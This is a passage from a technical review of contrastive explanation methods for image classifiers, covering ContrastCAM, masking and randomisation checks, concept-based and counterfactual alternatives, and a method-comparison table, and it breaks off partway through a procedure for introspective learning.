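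Naming a foil avoids the cancelling, because ContrastCAM and the logit margin subtract the map for Q itself instead of an average over many classes. The difference in size remains. Eriksson and colleagues expect contrastive maps to still be useful for comparing a confident wrong prediction with the correct class, but they leave this to future work.

### Does the test favour the winner?

Eriksson and colleagues object that the experiments they reproduced all use class probability to judge the maps. Weighted contrast comes from backpropagating a class probability, so it seems obvious that it should do better by that measure than a map made from a logit.

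This criticism is fair, but the result is still informative. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while the test blurs large parts of the picture, so a map made from the right gradient could still have failed. In Wang and Wang's earlier pixel test, accuracy also followed the probability rather than the logit, even though accuracy wasn't backpropagated. But accuracy isn't fully independent of the probability, since a picture counts as correct when its true class scores higher than all the others.

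More fundamentally, "Why P, rather than Q?" is a question about relative scores, so a test of the answer has to measure those scores. The objection does show that plain Grad-CAM is too weak a baseline, because it is meant for a different question. A fairer test would compare weighted contrast with the logit margin. In Eriksson and colleagues' version of the pixel test, max contrast, the margin with the runner-up as Q, also raised both probability and accuracy. Neither study reports blurring scores for max contrast, so the blurring results give no reason to prefer weighted contrast to the simpler margin.

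One way to avoid the circularity is to build a case where we know which feature the network uses. We could train a network on pictures of two classes that differ only in a small coloured mark, and check that it can't tell them apart without the mark. A faithful map for "Why P, rather than Q?" should highlight the mark.

### Vision transformers

The software is easy to adapt to a vision transformer, but the maps are often poor. Eriksson and colleagues fine-tuned one on Food-101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes, and took Grad-CAM's activations from a late attention block. Most maps seemed unrelated to the picture. Good ones were rare, and the block that produced them varied from picture to picture.

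They blame the way transformers mix information. A convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so a cell in an activation map roughly corresponds to a place in the picture. Attention can mix information from all patches from the first layer onwards. By the later layers, the values stored for a patch may depend more on the rest of the picture than on the patch itself.

Attention rollout is a partial remedy. Each attention layer has a matrix showing how much each patch draws on every other patch, and multiplying these matrices together traces the influence back to the original patches. A gradient-weighted version multiplies each attention value by the logit's gradient with respect to that value, then averages over the layer's attention heads before combining the layers. Eriksson and colleagues made this version contrastive by replacing the logit with the softmax probability and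 removing the ReLUs.

In a picture where the network split its probability between pad thai and rice, rollout highlighted the noodles for the first class and the rice for the second, and the contrastive version added detail. In a picture of sushi and ramen, where one class dominated and many others had probabilities around 0.05, the contrastive map looked much like the ordinary one. These are judgements by eye on a few pictures, because the blurring test covered only VGG-16.

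### Scores for contrastive questions

Elisha and colleagues propose four measures, each for a different type of question. The one for "Why this class and not that one?" is the contrastive contrastivity score (CCS). It blacks out the hottest 10% of the picture, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and summarises the gap between two class probabilities by the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\big[\,p_A(x_\alpha) - p_B(x_\alpha)\,\big]$$

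Here $x_\alpha$ is the picture with the fraction α where the map is hottest blacked out. In the experiments, A is the predicted class and B is the highest-scoring other class in the same group, such as another kind of car. As defined, the score applies to a map for "Why B, rather than A?". Blacking out the evidence for B should increase A's lead, so a higher score is better. A second measure, class group contrastivity (CGC), applies to a map for "Why A, and not the other classes in its group?". It averages two quantities, the fall in A's probability and the mean rise in the other classes' probabilities.

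The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were:

| Method | How it works | CCS | CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) | Integrates gradients over several layers | 25.07 | 5.38 |
| Contrastive Grad-CAM | Wang and Wang's method | 22.64 | 4.52 |
| Score-CAM | Uses activation maps as masks and measures their effect on the score | 22.10 | 4.40 |
| SHAP | Divides the score among parts of the picture | 15.91 | 3.32 |
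| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank picture and the real one | 13.48 | 2.68 |

ContrastCAM isn't in the table, but the method most similar to it ranks second. The methods ranked in the same order on the more modern ConvNeXt. On transformers, the adapted Grad-CAM came last, which fits Eriksson and colleagues' experience. With the ViT-Base model on ImageNet, it had a CCS of 12.49, compared with 14.66 for gradient-weighted rollout and 20.12 for IIA.

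CCS has a weakness as a test of a single map, because it measures the size of the gap, not how much the gap changes. Suppose A starts with a probability of 0.8 and B with 0.1. A map that highlights only irrelevant sky leaves the gap at 0.7 while the mask misses the object, so it scores fairly well without identifying anything relevant. Testing random masks of the same size would show how high an uninformative map can score, but the published tables don't include any.

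The scores also can't support comparisons between measures. Elisha and colleagues infer that questions about groups ("Why car, and not truck?") are easier to answer than questions about classes, because the two group measures gave higher scores. Those measures average probability changes over groups of at least five classes. Since the probabilities sum to 1, neither average can exceed 0.2, or 20 as a percentage. The reported scores for IIA are about 46 and 36, so the tables must use a scaling that isn't in the formulas. It is safer to compare methods within one column of a table.

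Even there, independent replication would help, because Elisha and two of the co-authors also developed IIA. On CDROP, an older contrastive measure, IIA came only third on ImageNet with ResNet-50 (7.85, behind 8.40 for Score-CAM and 8.15 for Grad-CAM). Elisha and colleagues treat this as evidence against CDROP because IIA's maps look focused and contrastive. That argument defeats the purpose of having a measure, since it relies on how the maps look. Their other criticisms are better. For example, the measure that CDROP builds on multiplies class scores together, which penalises a map when the foil had a low score to begin with.

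Blacking out pixels creates images unlike those in the training data, so some of the change in the scores may come from the black areas themselves. Elisha and colleagues repeated their tests with blur, noise and inpainting, which fills the removed area with plausible texture, and the trends stayed the same.

### Contrastive maps as a warning sign

Prabhushankar and AlRegib use contrastive maps to judge the ordinary "Why P?" map. Their method, VOICE, treats the variance across the contrastive maps for many foils as the ordinary map's uncertainty.

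The argument begins by splitting the variance of the network's output *y* into two parts, where *S* is the picture after masking with the explanation:

$$V[y] = V\big[E(y \mid S)\big] + E\big[V(y \mid S)\big]$$

Prabhushankar and AlRegib argue that masking tests address only the first term. The second term comes from features the explanation left out. VOICE estimates it with contrastive maps, because those maps should highlight features that could change the prediction. This is more an analogy than a calculation, since the variance between heat maps isn't the variance of the network's output. Still, their argument shows that an explanation can cheat on masking tests by keeping more of the picture, which makes the prediction easier to preserve.

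VOICE summarises the variance map with two numbers. One is its overlap with the "Why P?" map, which was larger for wrong predictions on VGG-16. For Grad-CAM on the same 500 ImageNet pictures, the average overlap was 0.53 for correct predictions and 0.62 for wrong ones with AlexNet, and 0.59 and 0.79 with DenseNet-169. The other is the variance map's mean divided by its standard deviation, which is higher when the variance spreads over the picture. This ratio was higher for wrong predictions in all 24 combinations of six networks and four explanation methods.

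The consistency is impressive, but it doesn't yet show that VOICE is useful for flagging wrong predictions. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, and lower confidence gives more classes enough probability to count as foils. The difference may therefore only repeat information already in the top probability, while requiring many backward passes. The paper compares its numbers with log-likelihood, which requires the true label. Comparing them with the top probability would be more practical because it needs no label.

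Some results also contradict the expected pattern. When Prabhushankar and AlRegib added increasing noise to a spoonbill photograph, the overlap for Grad-CAM gradually fell, as if the explanation were becoming more certain, until VGG-16 started to misclassify the bird. In tests on 19 kinds of damage to small pictures, the two numbers followed log-likelihood for blur and altered contrast, but deviated from it for moderately strong JPEG compression when the network was wrong. A correctly classified picture from outside ImageNet had a larger overlap than an ordinary one.

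A set of contrastive maps may also reveal a change that an ordinary map misses. In one example, Prabhushankar and AlRegib altered the dog-and-cat picture so that the network called the bullmastiff a boxer. The Grad-CAM map still highlighted the dog, but the variance map moved to the cat's face. Prabhushankar and AlRegib concede that their overlap measure isn't suited to detecting this change.

### Randomised weights

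A more basic check is whether the map depends on what the network has learned. The model randomisation test, associated with Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018), replaces the trained weights with random ones and regenerates the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining anything the network learned. Wang and Wang cite the same work to warn that pixel-level maps tend to show outlines and textures. People like such maps because they resemble the object, so a simple outline detector would do well if we judged maps by eye.

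Maps made from activations have a version of this problem. If we randomise only the final layer, the channel weights become random but the activation maps stay the same. If most of the activation is on the bird, the new map will probably highlight the bird too. Heat on the object is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful, and the test should check whether the heat stays on the *distinguishing* part.

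We need many random draws of the weights, because a map that depends on the weights can still match the original by chance in a single draw. In the bird network, the margin map highlights the neck because only the neck channel has a positive difference between its spoonbill and flamingo weights. If we draw all the weights independently from a distribution centred on zero, each of the three differences is positive half the time. The neck therefore stays in the map in half of all draws, and it is the only region left in one draw out of eight.

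ContrastCAM's loss complicates the test because randomising the network's parameters also changes the class probabilities. If all 1,000 classes become equally probable, P has only 0.1% of the weight set against Q, so the new map is almost entirely about Q. With the logit margin, P and Q keep equal and opposite weights, so the maps from before and after randomisation remain comparable.

Elisha and colleagues list randomisation among the established robustness checks, but their own four measures all rely on masking. They also cite *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) among works that find many explanation methods neither actionable nor trustworthy. A contrastive signal changes only the channel weights in Grad-CAM. The rest of the technique, including the coarse grid and the averaging of the slopes, stays the same, so a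 contrastive map can still have its general faults.

### Do the maps help people?

A faithful map can still be useless to the person looking at it. Two experiments described earlier tested contrastive explanations on people. The one by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues is encouraging, and Winikoff's is less so. Neither used heat maps from an image classifier, so both are weak evidence about ContrastCAM.

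Research on heat maps has often used weaker evidence. Ten of the methods in the 2022 survey relied on direct human judgement, but researchers had run randomised trials with people for only three. For the other seven, researchers showed pictures that they may have picked to suit their methods. One of the three was Grad-CAM, whose developers asked online workers to compare its maps of 90 images with maps from other methods. Such ratings show which map people prefer, and people may prefer the map that best outlines the object.

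A better trial of ContrastCAM would test whether people can use the map to predict what the network will do. Participants could study several pictures that the network labelled spoonbills, each with a map for "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?". They would then see edited pictures, such as a spoonbill with a longer neck or a white body, and predict which of the two birds the network would favour. Comparison groups would see no maps, plain Grad-CAM maps, or contrastive maps for an unrelated foil. Including the last group would show whether the choice of foil matters or whether any extra picture helps.

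This would need a fairly large sample. If 60% of answers are correct with Grad-CAM and 70% with ContrastCAM, and each person answers one question, the test would need about 350 people in each group, by a standard calculation, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each person several questions reduces that number, but not proportionally, because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

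### A checklist for a new map

These checks take a few dozen extra runs of the network, and anyone with access to its weights can do them:

1. **Swap P and Q.** With the logit margin, every total should change sign exactly, and any other result means a mistake in the code. ContrastCAM's loss doesn't contain P, so swapping means using P as the target. The two maps should then have no region in common, unless a third class is involved. In the earlier photograph with a fox behind the spoonbill, the fox's face has a total of 1.80 both with flamingo as the target and with spoonbill. The same face can't favour each bird over the other, so it must be there for another reason.

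2. **Mask the lit region and measure the logit margin.** It should fall by more than it does when you mask a random region of the same size, or the hottest region of the plain Grad-CAM map. Record the two logits separately as well, to see whether P lost support or Q gained it. Repeat with blur and with a flat colour. If the results disagree, the network may be reacting to the mask.

3. **Keep the lit region and mask the rest.** If P still beats Q, the region is enough to decide between them. If masking the lit region in the previous step made little difference, the network probably has other evidence for the same choice, and a caption that gives the region as *the* reason is wrong.

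4. **Randomise the weights.** Start with the final layer, then randomise the earlier layers as well. Use the logit margin, keep P and Q fixed, and make at least 20 draws. Compare the location of the hottest cells across draws, because smooth, coarse maps can look similar overall even when their peaks are in different places.

5. **Repeat under small noise.** Add noise too weak to change the prediction or move the margin much, and make the map for 20 noisy copies. Fix P beforehand. In the VOICE experiment, different random noise at the same strength sometimes led to different predictions, so the maps were answering different questions. If the peak moves from the neck to the wing while the margin stays the same, the map is too unstable to support a claim about either.

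## Methods to use when a heat map cannot answer

A contrastive heat map can pass all of these checks and still not answer the user's question. It can't highlight something that is missing from the picture, and it doesn't show what would have to change in a red area for the network to prefer Q. Other methods address such questions, but they usually need more computation or more data.

### Naming what is absent

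Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues designed the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM, 2018) partly for this purpose. For a picture that the network labels P, CEM looks for a *pertinent positive* and a *pertinent negative*. The pertinent positive is a minimal part of the picture that is enough on its own for the network to predict P. The pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would stop the network from predicting P, so it has to be absent. For example, a stroke across the open top of a handwritten 4 turns it into a 9, so that stroke is a pertinent negative for "4".

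To find a pertinent negative, CEM searches over additions δ to the picture *x*. With $s_i$ for the network's score for class *i*, it minimises

$$a\,\max\Big(s_P(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq P}s_i(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

The first term falls until some other class leads P by κ. The next two keep the addition small and confine it to a few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild typical pictures. It rebuilds unusual pictures badly, so the last term penalises additions that look unnatural. The constants *a*, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

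For a pertinent positive, δ is a part of the picture itself, and P has to win on that part alone:

$$a\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq P}s_i(\delta)-s_P(\delta),\,-\kappa\Big)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|\delta-\mathrm{AE}(\delta)\|_2^2$$

In both formulas, the foil can be any class other than P. To ask about a particular Q, we can replace $\max_{i\neq P}s_i$ with $s_Q$ in the first formula.

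CEM suits handwritten digits, one of the three kinds of data Dhurandhar and colleagues used. The background of a digit is blank, so "adding" means adding ink. A photograph has no blank value, since a black pixel can be as much a part of the scene as a white one. Tiny changes spread over a photograph can also change the prediction without forming anything recognisable. The autoencoder has to rule these out, which is much harder for colour photographs than for digits. Each explanation also requires a search with many forward and backward passes, while ContrastCAM requires one of each.

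Adding whole concepts avoids some of these problems. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) describes an earlier method that does this, CoCoX, by Arjun Akula and colleagues (2020). CoCoX groups a network's features into visual concepts and looks for the smallest set that would change the prediction if added or removed. Its explanation could include the letters missing from a no-left-turn sign, which a heat map can't show.

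### Seeing what would turn P into Q

Yash Goyal and colleagues (2019) explain a prediction using a second photograph, which shows an example of Q. Their method replaces cells in the first photograph's grid of activations with cells from the second's, runs the edited grid through the rest of the network, and searches for the fewest replacements that make the network predict Q. The user sees the corresponding regions in both photographs, such as a spoonbill's straight neck and a flamingo's curved one, and doesn't have to remember what a flamingo's neck looks like.

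In the invented bird network, replacing the neck cell with a flamingo's neck cell is enough to make the network predict flamingo. The straight-neck channel is inactive in the flamingo's cell, so the replacement has the same effect as erasing the neck. Replacing a body cell with an equally pink one has no effect.

The method needs no extra training, but the search takes a lot of computation. On VGG-16's 14 × 14 grid, there are 196 × 196, or 38,416, ways to make a single replacement. The edited grid also may not match any possible photograph. Each cell can depend on most of its original picture, so a "neck" cell may also contain information about the flamingo's pond.

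For misclassified pictures, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, take the replacements from 20 correctly classified pictures. Q is the correct class, and the procedure is:

1. Weaken the activations around each cell in turn and record how far the prediction score falls.
2. Take the cell with the largest fall.
3. Replace it with a cell that resembles it and also raises the probability of the correct class.
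4. Repeat until the network predicts the correct class, or give up after 100 rounds.

They call the falls in step 1 approximate Shapley values. A true Shapley value averages a cell's effect over all combinations of other cells, while this procedure measures its effect only when the others are present. If two cells carry the same evidence, weakening either alone may do little, so both can look unimportant. Step 1 also takes 196 partial forward passes per round on a 14 × 14 grid.

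SCOUT, by Pei Wang and Nuno Vasconcelos (2020), does not use the search. It makes a heat map for each class and multiplies the map for P by the inverse of the map for Q, so only regions that are hot for P and cool for Q stay hot. It also multiplies by a third factor that represents the network's confidence. SCOUT then repeats this on a picture of Q with the classes swapped, and shows the two regions side by side.

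Multiplication has a drawback. Suppose that the body adds 3 to the spoonbill logit and 1 to the flamingo logit, and that nothing else adds more to the flamingo logit. The inverse of the flamingo map is then zero on the body, so the product is zero too, although the body favours spoonbill by 2. Subtraction would keep it. This may help to explain a result from Xie and colleagues, who compared the two operations on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. With two networks, two heat-map methods and two contrastive scores, subtraction did better in all eight comparisons. (One sentence in their paper has the order reversed.)

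Goyal's team and the SCOUT team also used their explanations to teach people to tell similar bird species apart. Learners studied labelled photographs with the distinguishing regions marked, then classified new birds on their own. Both teams reported that the explanations helped. This result is stronger evidence of usefulness than a preference rating, because the learners had to apply what they had seen. But it isn't a test of faithfulness, since a faithful explanation of a network that relied on the background might teach people nothing about the birds.

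### Comparing two actual pictures

A heat map for one picture answers at most half of the question "Why is this one a spoonbill and that one a flamingo?" *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this question with a method called Counterfactual Contrastive Explanation (CCE), which splits it into two contrastive questions: why the first picture is P rather than Q, and why the second is Q rather than P.

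For each question, CCE makes five slightly altered copies of the picture, in which P's logit should fall and Q's should rise while the other logits stay the same. It then makes Grad-CAM-style maps for Q, without the ReLU, before and after the alteration. Places where Q's total falls form the "positive" map, which should show what matters for P, and places where it rises form the "negative" map, which should show what favours Q.

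The alterations are tiny. The square root of the sum of squared changes is at most 2.0 across 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1. That is an average of at most about 0.005 per value, or a little over one step on the usual 0–255 scale. A person looking at the altered spoonbill won't see a longer or more curved neck. Zhang, Yin and Lee object that an explanation built on imperceptible changes is unconvincing.

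The published objective has a further problem:

$$y_P^2 - y_Q^2 + \gamma\,D$$

*D* measures how much the other logits change. Minimising $-y_Q^2$ pushes $y_Q$ further from zero, whether it is positive or negative. In the bird network, the fox logit is −1, so the search would make it more negative and "fox" less likely. If the code follows this formula, CCE could fail for remote foils.

The example maps are also hard to interpret. For "Why flamingo, rather than spoonbill?", Wang and colleagues write that the negative map highlights the heads, which differ, and the positive map emphasises the similarity of the bodies. But the positive map is meant to show what favours flamingo over spoonbill, so it shouldn't highlight a body that both birds share.

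Their numerical tests concern the simpler question "Why P?". The insertion test starts with a blurred picture and restores the hottest regions first, the deletion test blurs the hottest regions first, and the difference between the two scores summarises the result. The comparison includes ContrastCAM, which makes it a rare outside measurement of the method:

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Seconds per picture |
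|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 37.56 | 30.21 | not listed |
| ContrastCAM | 39.26 | 35.82 | 0.93 |
| SCOUT | 38.91 | 39.62 | 16.17 |
| CCE | 40.06 | 40.99 | 4.17 |

CCE's lead is small. Another method, CALM, scored 39.95 on ResNet-50. These tests track only P's score, so they don't show which method best separates P from Q.

In a study, 100 engineering students rated how far each map convinced them of the network's result. CCE averaged 4.34 out of 5 and Grad-CAM averaged 4.02, but these ratings measure persuasion rather than understanding. For the two-picture question, Wang and colleagues show only an ostrich and a copy altered to make the network call it a bustard, so they have not demonstrated that CCE can compare two different photographs.

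Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, compare a picture with a whole reference group, such as a set of flamingo photographs. They average each activation map to one number per channel, which gives a list *z* for the picture and a mean list μ for the group. The channel weights are

$$w = (S + \lambda I)^{-1}(z - \mu)$$

where *S* measures how the channels vary within the group. A channel therefore gets a large weight if the picture differs from the flamingos and the flamingos resemble one another. The small constant λ, times the identity matrix *I*, keeps the inverse stable. As in Grad-CAM, the map is the sum of the activation maps multiplied by their weights.

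The reference group can also come from the *same* class as the picture being explained, to show what is odd about that picture. When Li and colleagues compared misread zeros with ordinary handwritten zeros, the maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray curves, which are plausible reasons for the errors.

SCOUT's developers tested it on contrasts between bird species by checking whether the highlighted regions matched the body parts that differ according to human annotations. Precision is the share of highlighted parts that are correct, and recall is the share of correct parts that the method highlights. The same developers later built the GALORE framework.

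| Method | Precision, similar foil | Recall, similar foil | Precision, random foil | Recall, random foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| GALORE | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| DiffCAM | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Precision is higher for random foils, probably because two unrelated birds differ nearly everywhere. On chest X-rays, DiffCAM also located signs of pneumonia better than Grad-CAM, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.492 versus 0.467. Both tests compare the maps with human annotations, so neither shows what the network relied on.

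This matters more for DiffCAM than for Grad-CAM, because its formula doesn't use the network's prediction or its final weights. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the method also works on networks without class outputs. But it means that DiffCAM can highlight a difference that has no effect on the prediction. To see this, compare the invented spoonbill picture with a second picture that the same network labels flamingo:

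| Channel | First picture | Second picture | Difference | Weight in the logit margin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight neck | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fox-like patch | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

With only one reference picture, *S* is zero and DiffCAM's weights are proportional to the differences. In the first picture, the patch is then 60% as hot as the neck, although the patch lowers the network's spoonbill score.

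The last column gives a better answer for any network that averages its final maps. Such a network computes each logit from the channel averages, so the difference between the two pictures' margins splits exactly among the channels:

$$\big(y_P-y_Q\big)-\big(y'_P-y'_Q\big)=\sum_k\big(w_k^P-w_k^Q\big)\big(z_k-z'_k\big)$$

The primes mark the second picture, and here $w_k^c$ is the network's own weight for channel *k* and class *c*. The margins are 2 and −0.2, and the contributions add up to their difference, 2.2. The calculation takes two forward passes. It also accounts for features absent from the first picture, because a channel active only in the second still gets a contribution.

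Small reference groups are also a problem for DiffCAM. CUB-200 has about 30 training photographs per species. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels, but 30 photographs can vary in at most 29 independent directions. *S* is zero in all the others, so a small λ makes the weights there very large. The map may then depend more on λ than on how flamingos vary, so it helps to try several values of λ when the group is small.

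### Explaining all the top classes

Separate Grad-CAM maps do little to explain why a network divides its probability among several labels if the maps all cover the same object. Xie and colleagues therefore sort the top classes into "confusion clusters" and make contrasts in two stages. For one picture of two instruments, ResNet-50's top labels are cello (0.839), acoustic guitar (0.081), banjo (0.036), violin (0.021) and electric guitar (0.008). The first stage separates cello and violin, which concern the instrument on the right, from the other three labels, which concern the one on the left. The second stage contrasts the labels within each cluster. In the cello and violin cluster, the broad bottom of the instrument favours cello, and the middle of its strings favours violin.

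To prepare, the CWOX-2s method runs the network on the training pictures and lists the top classes for each one. A statistical model then groups classes that often appear together in these lists. The groups can differ from a dictionary's categories. Screwdriver and syringe end up close together because they look alike, and computer keyboard and mouse because they appear in the same photographs.

For a new picture, the method takes up to five top classes, stopping earlier if their probabilities exceed 0.95 in total. It gives each cluster *C* a single logit,

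$$y_C=\log\sum_{c\in C}e^{y_c}$$

and subtracts the heat map for the other clusters from the map for this one. Within the region that remains, it makes the same kind of subtraction for each class against the rest of its cluster.

Xie and colleagues tested how well people could match two unlabelled maps to two labels that the network confuses, such as ambulance and police van. They recruited 60 postgraduates from a machine-learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates without such training, and divided each group among three methods:

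| Maps | Postgraduates correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|
| A separate map for each class | 45% | 40% |
| SCOUT-style multiplication | 57% | 51% |
| CWOX-2s | 83% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the separate maps were no help. The gain from CWOX-2s is large, though each figure comes from only about 20 people and a limited selection of pictures. Maps also score better on this task if they match people's ideas of the labels. For example, people would match a map of a red cross to "ambulance" whether or not the network used the cross.

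The masking tests measure faithfulness. With ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM, CWOX-2s had a contrastive drop score (CDROP) of 0.082, compared with 0.068 for separate maps and 0.052 for SCOUT-style multiplication. However, the test compared each class with the others in its own cluster, which is the same contrast CWOX-2s makes. The one-stage methods contrast each class with all other top classes, so the test puts them at a disadvantage.

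The computing time depends mainly on the underlying heat-map method. Xie and colleagues got the best scores with RISE, which covers the picture with many random masks and records the effect of each. In Wang and colleagues' timings, one RISE map took 39 seconds.

### Getting an answer in concepts

A red patch over a beagle's face in a heat map could reflect the face's shape, colour or markings. Visser and colleagues try to separate these by dividing the logit margin among concepts instead of regions. They extract ten concepts for a class by feeding pictures of it through the network and approximating the activations as sums of ten recurring patterns, none with negative values. Each concept is a direction in the space of channels, and the user sees it as image crops where it is strong.

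They then measure each concept's effect on the margin with Integrated Gradients, starting from a point where every concept is absent. If only a linear layer separates the activations from the logits, the gradient is constant and the result simplifies to

$$\text{importance}_i = u_i\,(v_P-v_Q)\cdot d_i$$

where $u_i$ is the strength of concept *i* in the picture, $d_i$ is its direction, and $v_c$ contains the final layer's weights for class *c*. A positive score favours P and a negative one favours Q. Showing the effects on the two logits separately also reveals concepts that strongly support both classes and nearly cancel in the margin.

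Visser and colleagues found this pattern when they contrasted beagles with English foxhounds. One concept that was important for "beagle" in general had little effect on the choice between the two breeds. Another concept favoured foxhound, although a standard method would list it as a beagle feature. When the foil was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network less often confuses with a beagle, more concepts clearly favoured beagle.

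To test the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the top two concepts from the activations for 202 pairs of classes. This moved the margin in the expected direction more than removing two random concepts did. It also had a larger effect than removing the concepts that matter most for P in general, and the difference was clearest when the removed concepts favoured the foil. Ten concepts reproduce the activations only approximately, so they advise caution about the sizes of the scores. They didn't test the explanations on people, who would have to work out from the crops what each concept means.

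An absent concept always scores zero because $u_i$ is zero. We could fix this by replacing the starting point with the average concept strengths $\bar u^Q$ in pictures of Q, which changes the first factor to $u_i-\bar u_i^Q$. Suppose a "long legs" concept has an average strength of 2 in foxhound pictures and 0 in this beagle picture, and each unit lowers the beagle-over-foxhound margin by 0.5. Its score is then (0 − 2) × (−0.5) = 1, so the lack of long legs favours beagle. This change requires concepts from both breeds, but Visser and colleagues extracted theirs only from the target class.

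Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid (2025), in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, explain a classification by comparing the concepts in two pictures. They trained a VGG-16 network to distinguish teapots from vases. To explain why a picture is a teapot, their method finds the correctly classified vase that is most similar to it in the network's internal features. It then ranks the channels of a late layer by their relevance to each prediction, treats each channel as a concept, and removes the concepts that appear in both rankings. The answer is a sentence of the form "This picture is a teapot instead of a vase because it contains these concepts and lacks those."

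This format comes close to Lipton's Difference Condition, and it can name absent features. However, it removes every shared concept, including those that count more for one class than the other. The explanations are also long. The median one contained about 17 concepts, even counting only the most relevant, and someone has to name each concept by looking at example pictures.

Kaidashova and colleagues divided the concepts into four groups, each accounting for a quarter of the total relevance. The median explanation length rose from 17 in the most relevant group to about 40, 78 and 100 in the others. The grouping largely guarantees their conclusion that highly relevant concepts give simpler explanations, because it takes fewer of them to make up a quarter of the total. For example, if the relevance scores are one 4, two 2s, four 1s and eight 0.5s, each group adds up to 4, and the groups contain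 1, 2, 4 and 8 concepts.

Their robustness test is more informative. Turning the pictures upside down significantly changed the length of the explanations only in the least relevant group, while random noise changed it in all four. They report shorter explanations in their results but longer ones in their discussion, so the direction of the change is unclear. They also didn't check whether the concepts stayed the same, so an explanation could keep its length while its content changed completely.

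### The same term without a foil

Someone searching for these methods will also find research on formal explanations that uses "contrastive explanation" in another sense. There, it means a minimal set of features whose change is enough to change the prediction to *anything* else. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, start from this definition. For an input *v* that the model *M* labels P, a set of features *X* qualifies if

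$$\exists x:\quad x_j=v_j \text{ for every } j\notin X \quad\text{and}\quad M(x)\neq P$$

and no smaller set inside *X* would do. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set that guarantees P as long as it stays fixed, whatever happens to the other features.

In Miller's insect table, "six legs" is a formal contrastive explanation of "Bee" because changing the number of legs gives "Unknown", but it does not answer "Why bee, rather than fly?". We can restore the foil by replacing $M(x)\neq P$ with $M(x)=Q$. The only minimal set of features to change to get "Fly" is then the stinger and the wings together, which agrees with Miller's account.

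Canizales and colleagues apply the formal definition to concepts. They translate a network's activations into the space of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, where a phrase such as "harbour" has its own direction. They then erase combinations of concepts, translate the result back, and check whether the prediction changes. For some correctly classified images of ships, erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changes the prediction.

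Checking every combination would be impossible with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. The searches therefore rely on the assumption that once the classifier predicts P again, restoring another erased concept never changes that prediction. This reduces each check to one forward pass. Even so, each run had a time limit of ten hours. For correctly classified cars, one search found an average of 8 contrastive explanations per picture, and another found about 1,600.

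In each of the four sets of pictures discussed in detail, at least one erasure method could account for every picture with five or fewer of these explanations. This makes the approach useful for finding patterns in a network's errors. But some of the common explanations are strange, such as "fairy" and "coal" for satellite pictures of annual crops. They may show that the network relies on irrelevant features, or they may come from the translation into CLIP's space.

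### Which method for which need

| What the user needs | Method | Main cost | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing feature, in simple images such as digits | CEM | A search for each picture, plus an autoencoder | Add Q to the objective, or the foil can be any class |
| A change that would make the network predict Q | Region swapping (Goyal and colleagues) | A picture of Q and thousands of possible swaps | The edited activations may not match any real picture |
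| Matching regions in pictures of P and Q | SCOUT | A picture of Q and maps for both classes | Multiplication can hide a feature that counts unequally |
| The features behind an error | Feature replacement (Zhang, Yin and Lee) | 20 correctly classified pictures and up to 100 rounds | Two cells with the same evidence can both look unimportant |
| Why this picture is P and that one is Q | The split of the margin difference among channels | Two forward passes | It is exact only for networks that average their final maps |
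| How a picture differs from a group | DiffCAM | A reference group, ideally a large one | The difference may not affect the prediction |
| Why the network hesitates between several labels | CWOX-2s | One pass over the training pictures, then several maps | Clusters can contain objects that merely appear together |
| Kinds of feature instead of places | Contrastive concept importance | Extracting concepts for each class | The user has to interpret the concepts, and absent ones score zero |
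| A list of what is present and absent | Comparison with the most similar picture of Q | A search for that picture and a ranking of concepts | The lists are long and change under noise |
| A minimal set of concepts that the prediction depends on | Formal contrastive explanation | Up to hours of searching | It usually has no named foil |

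## Using contrastive gradients to improve predictions

An explanation normally doesn't change the prediction, but Prabhushankar and AlRegib also tried using contrastive explanations to correct predictions. They fed gradients to a small second network that classifies the picture again. Prabhushankar's doctoral thesis, *Contrastive Reasoning in Neural Networks* (2021), presents this as a new way for networks to make decisions. *Introspective Learning* turns it into a two-stage classifier.

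The intuition is that a picture of a spoonbill may contain just enough noise for the first network to call it a flamingo. If we then ask "Why P, rather than Q?" for every class Q, the answers together may still point to spoonbill. Prabhushankar and AlRegib call the first stage "sensing" and the second "reflection".

### The procedure

1. Train a classifier as usual on clean pictures, and leave its weights alone from then on.
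2. Run a picture through it.
3. For each of the *N* classes, put that class where the label would be, compute the loss, and take its gradient with respect to the weights of the last fully connected layer.
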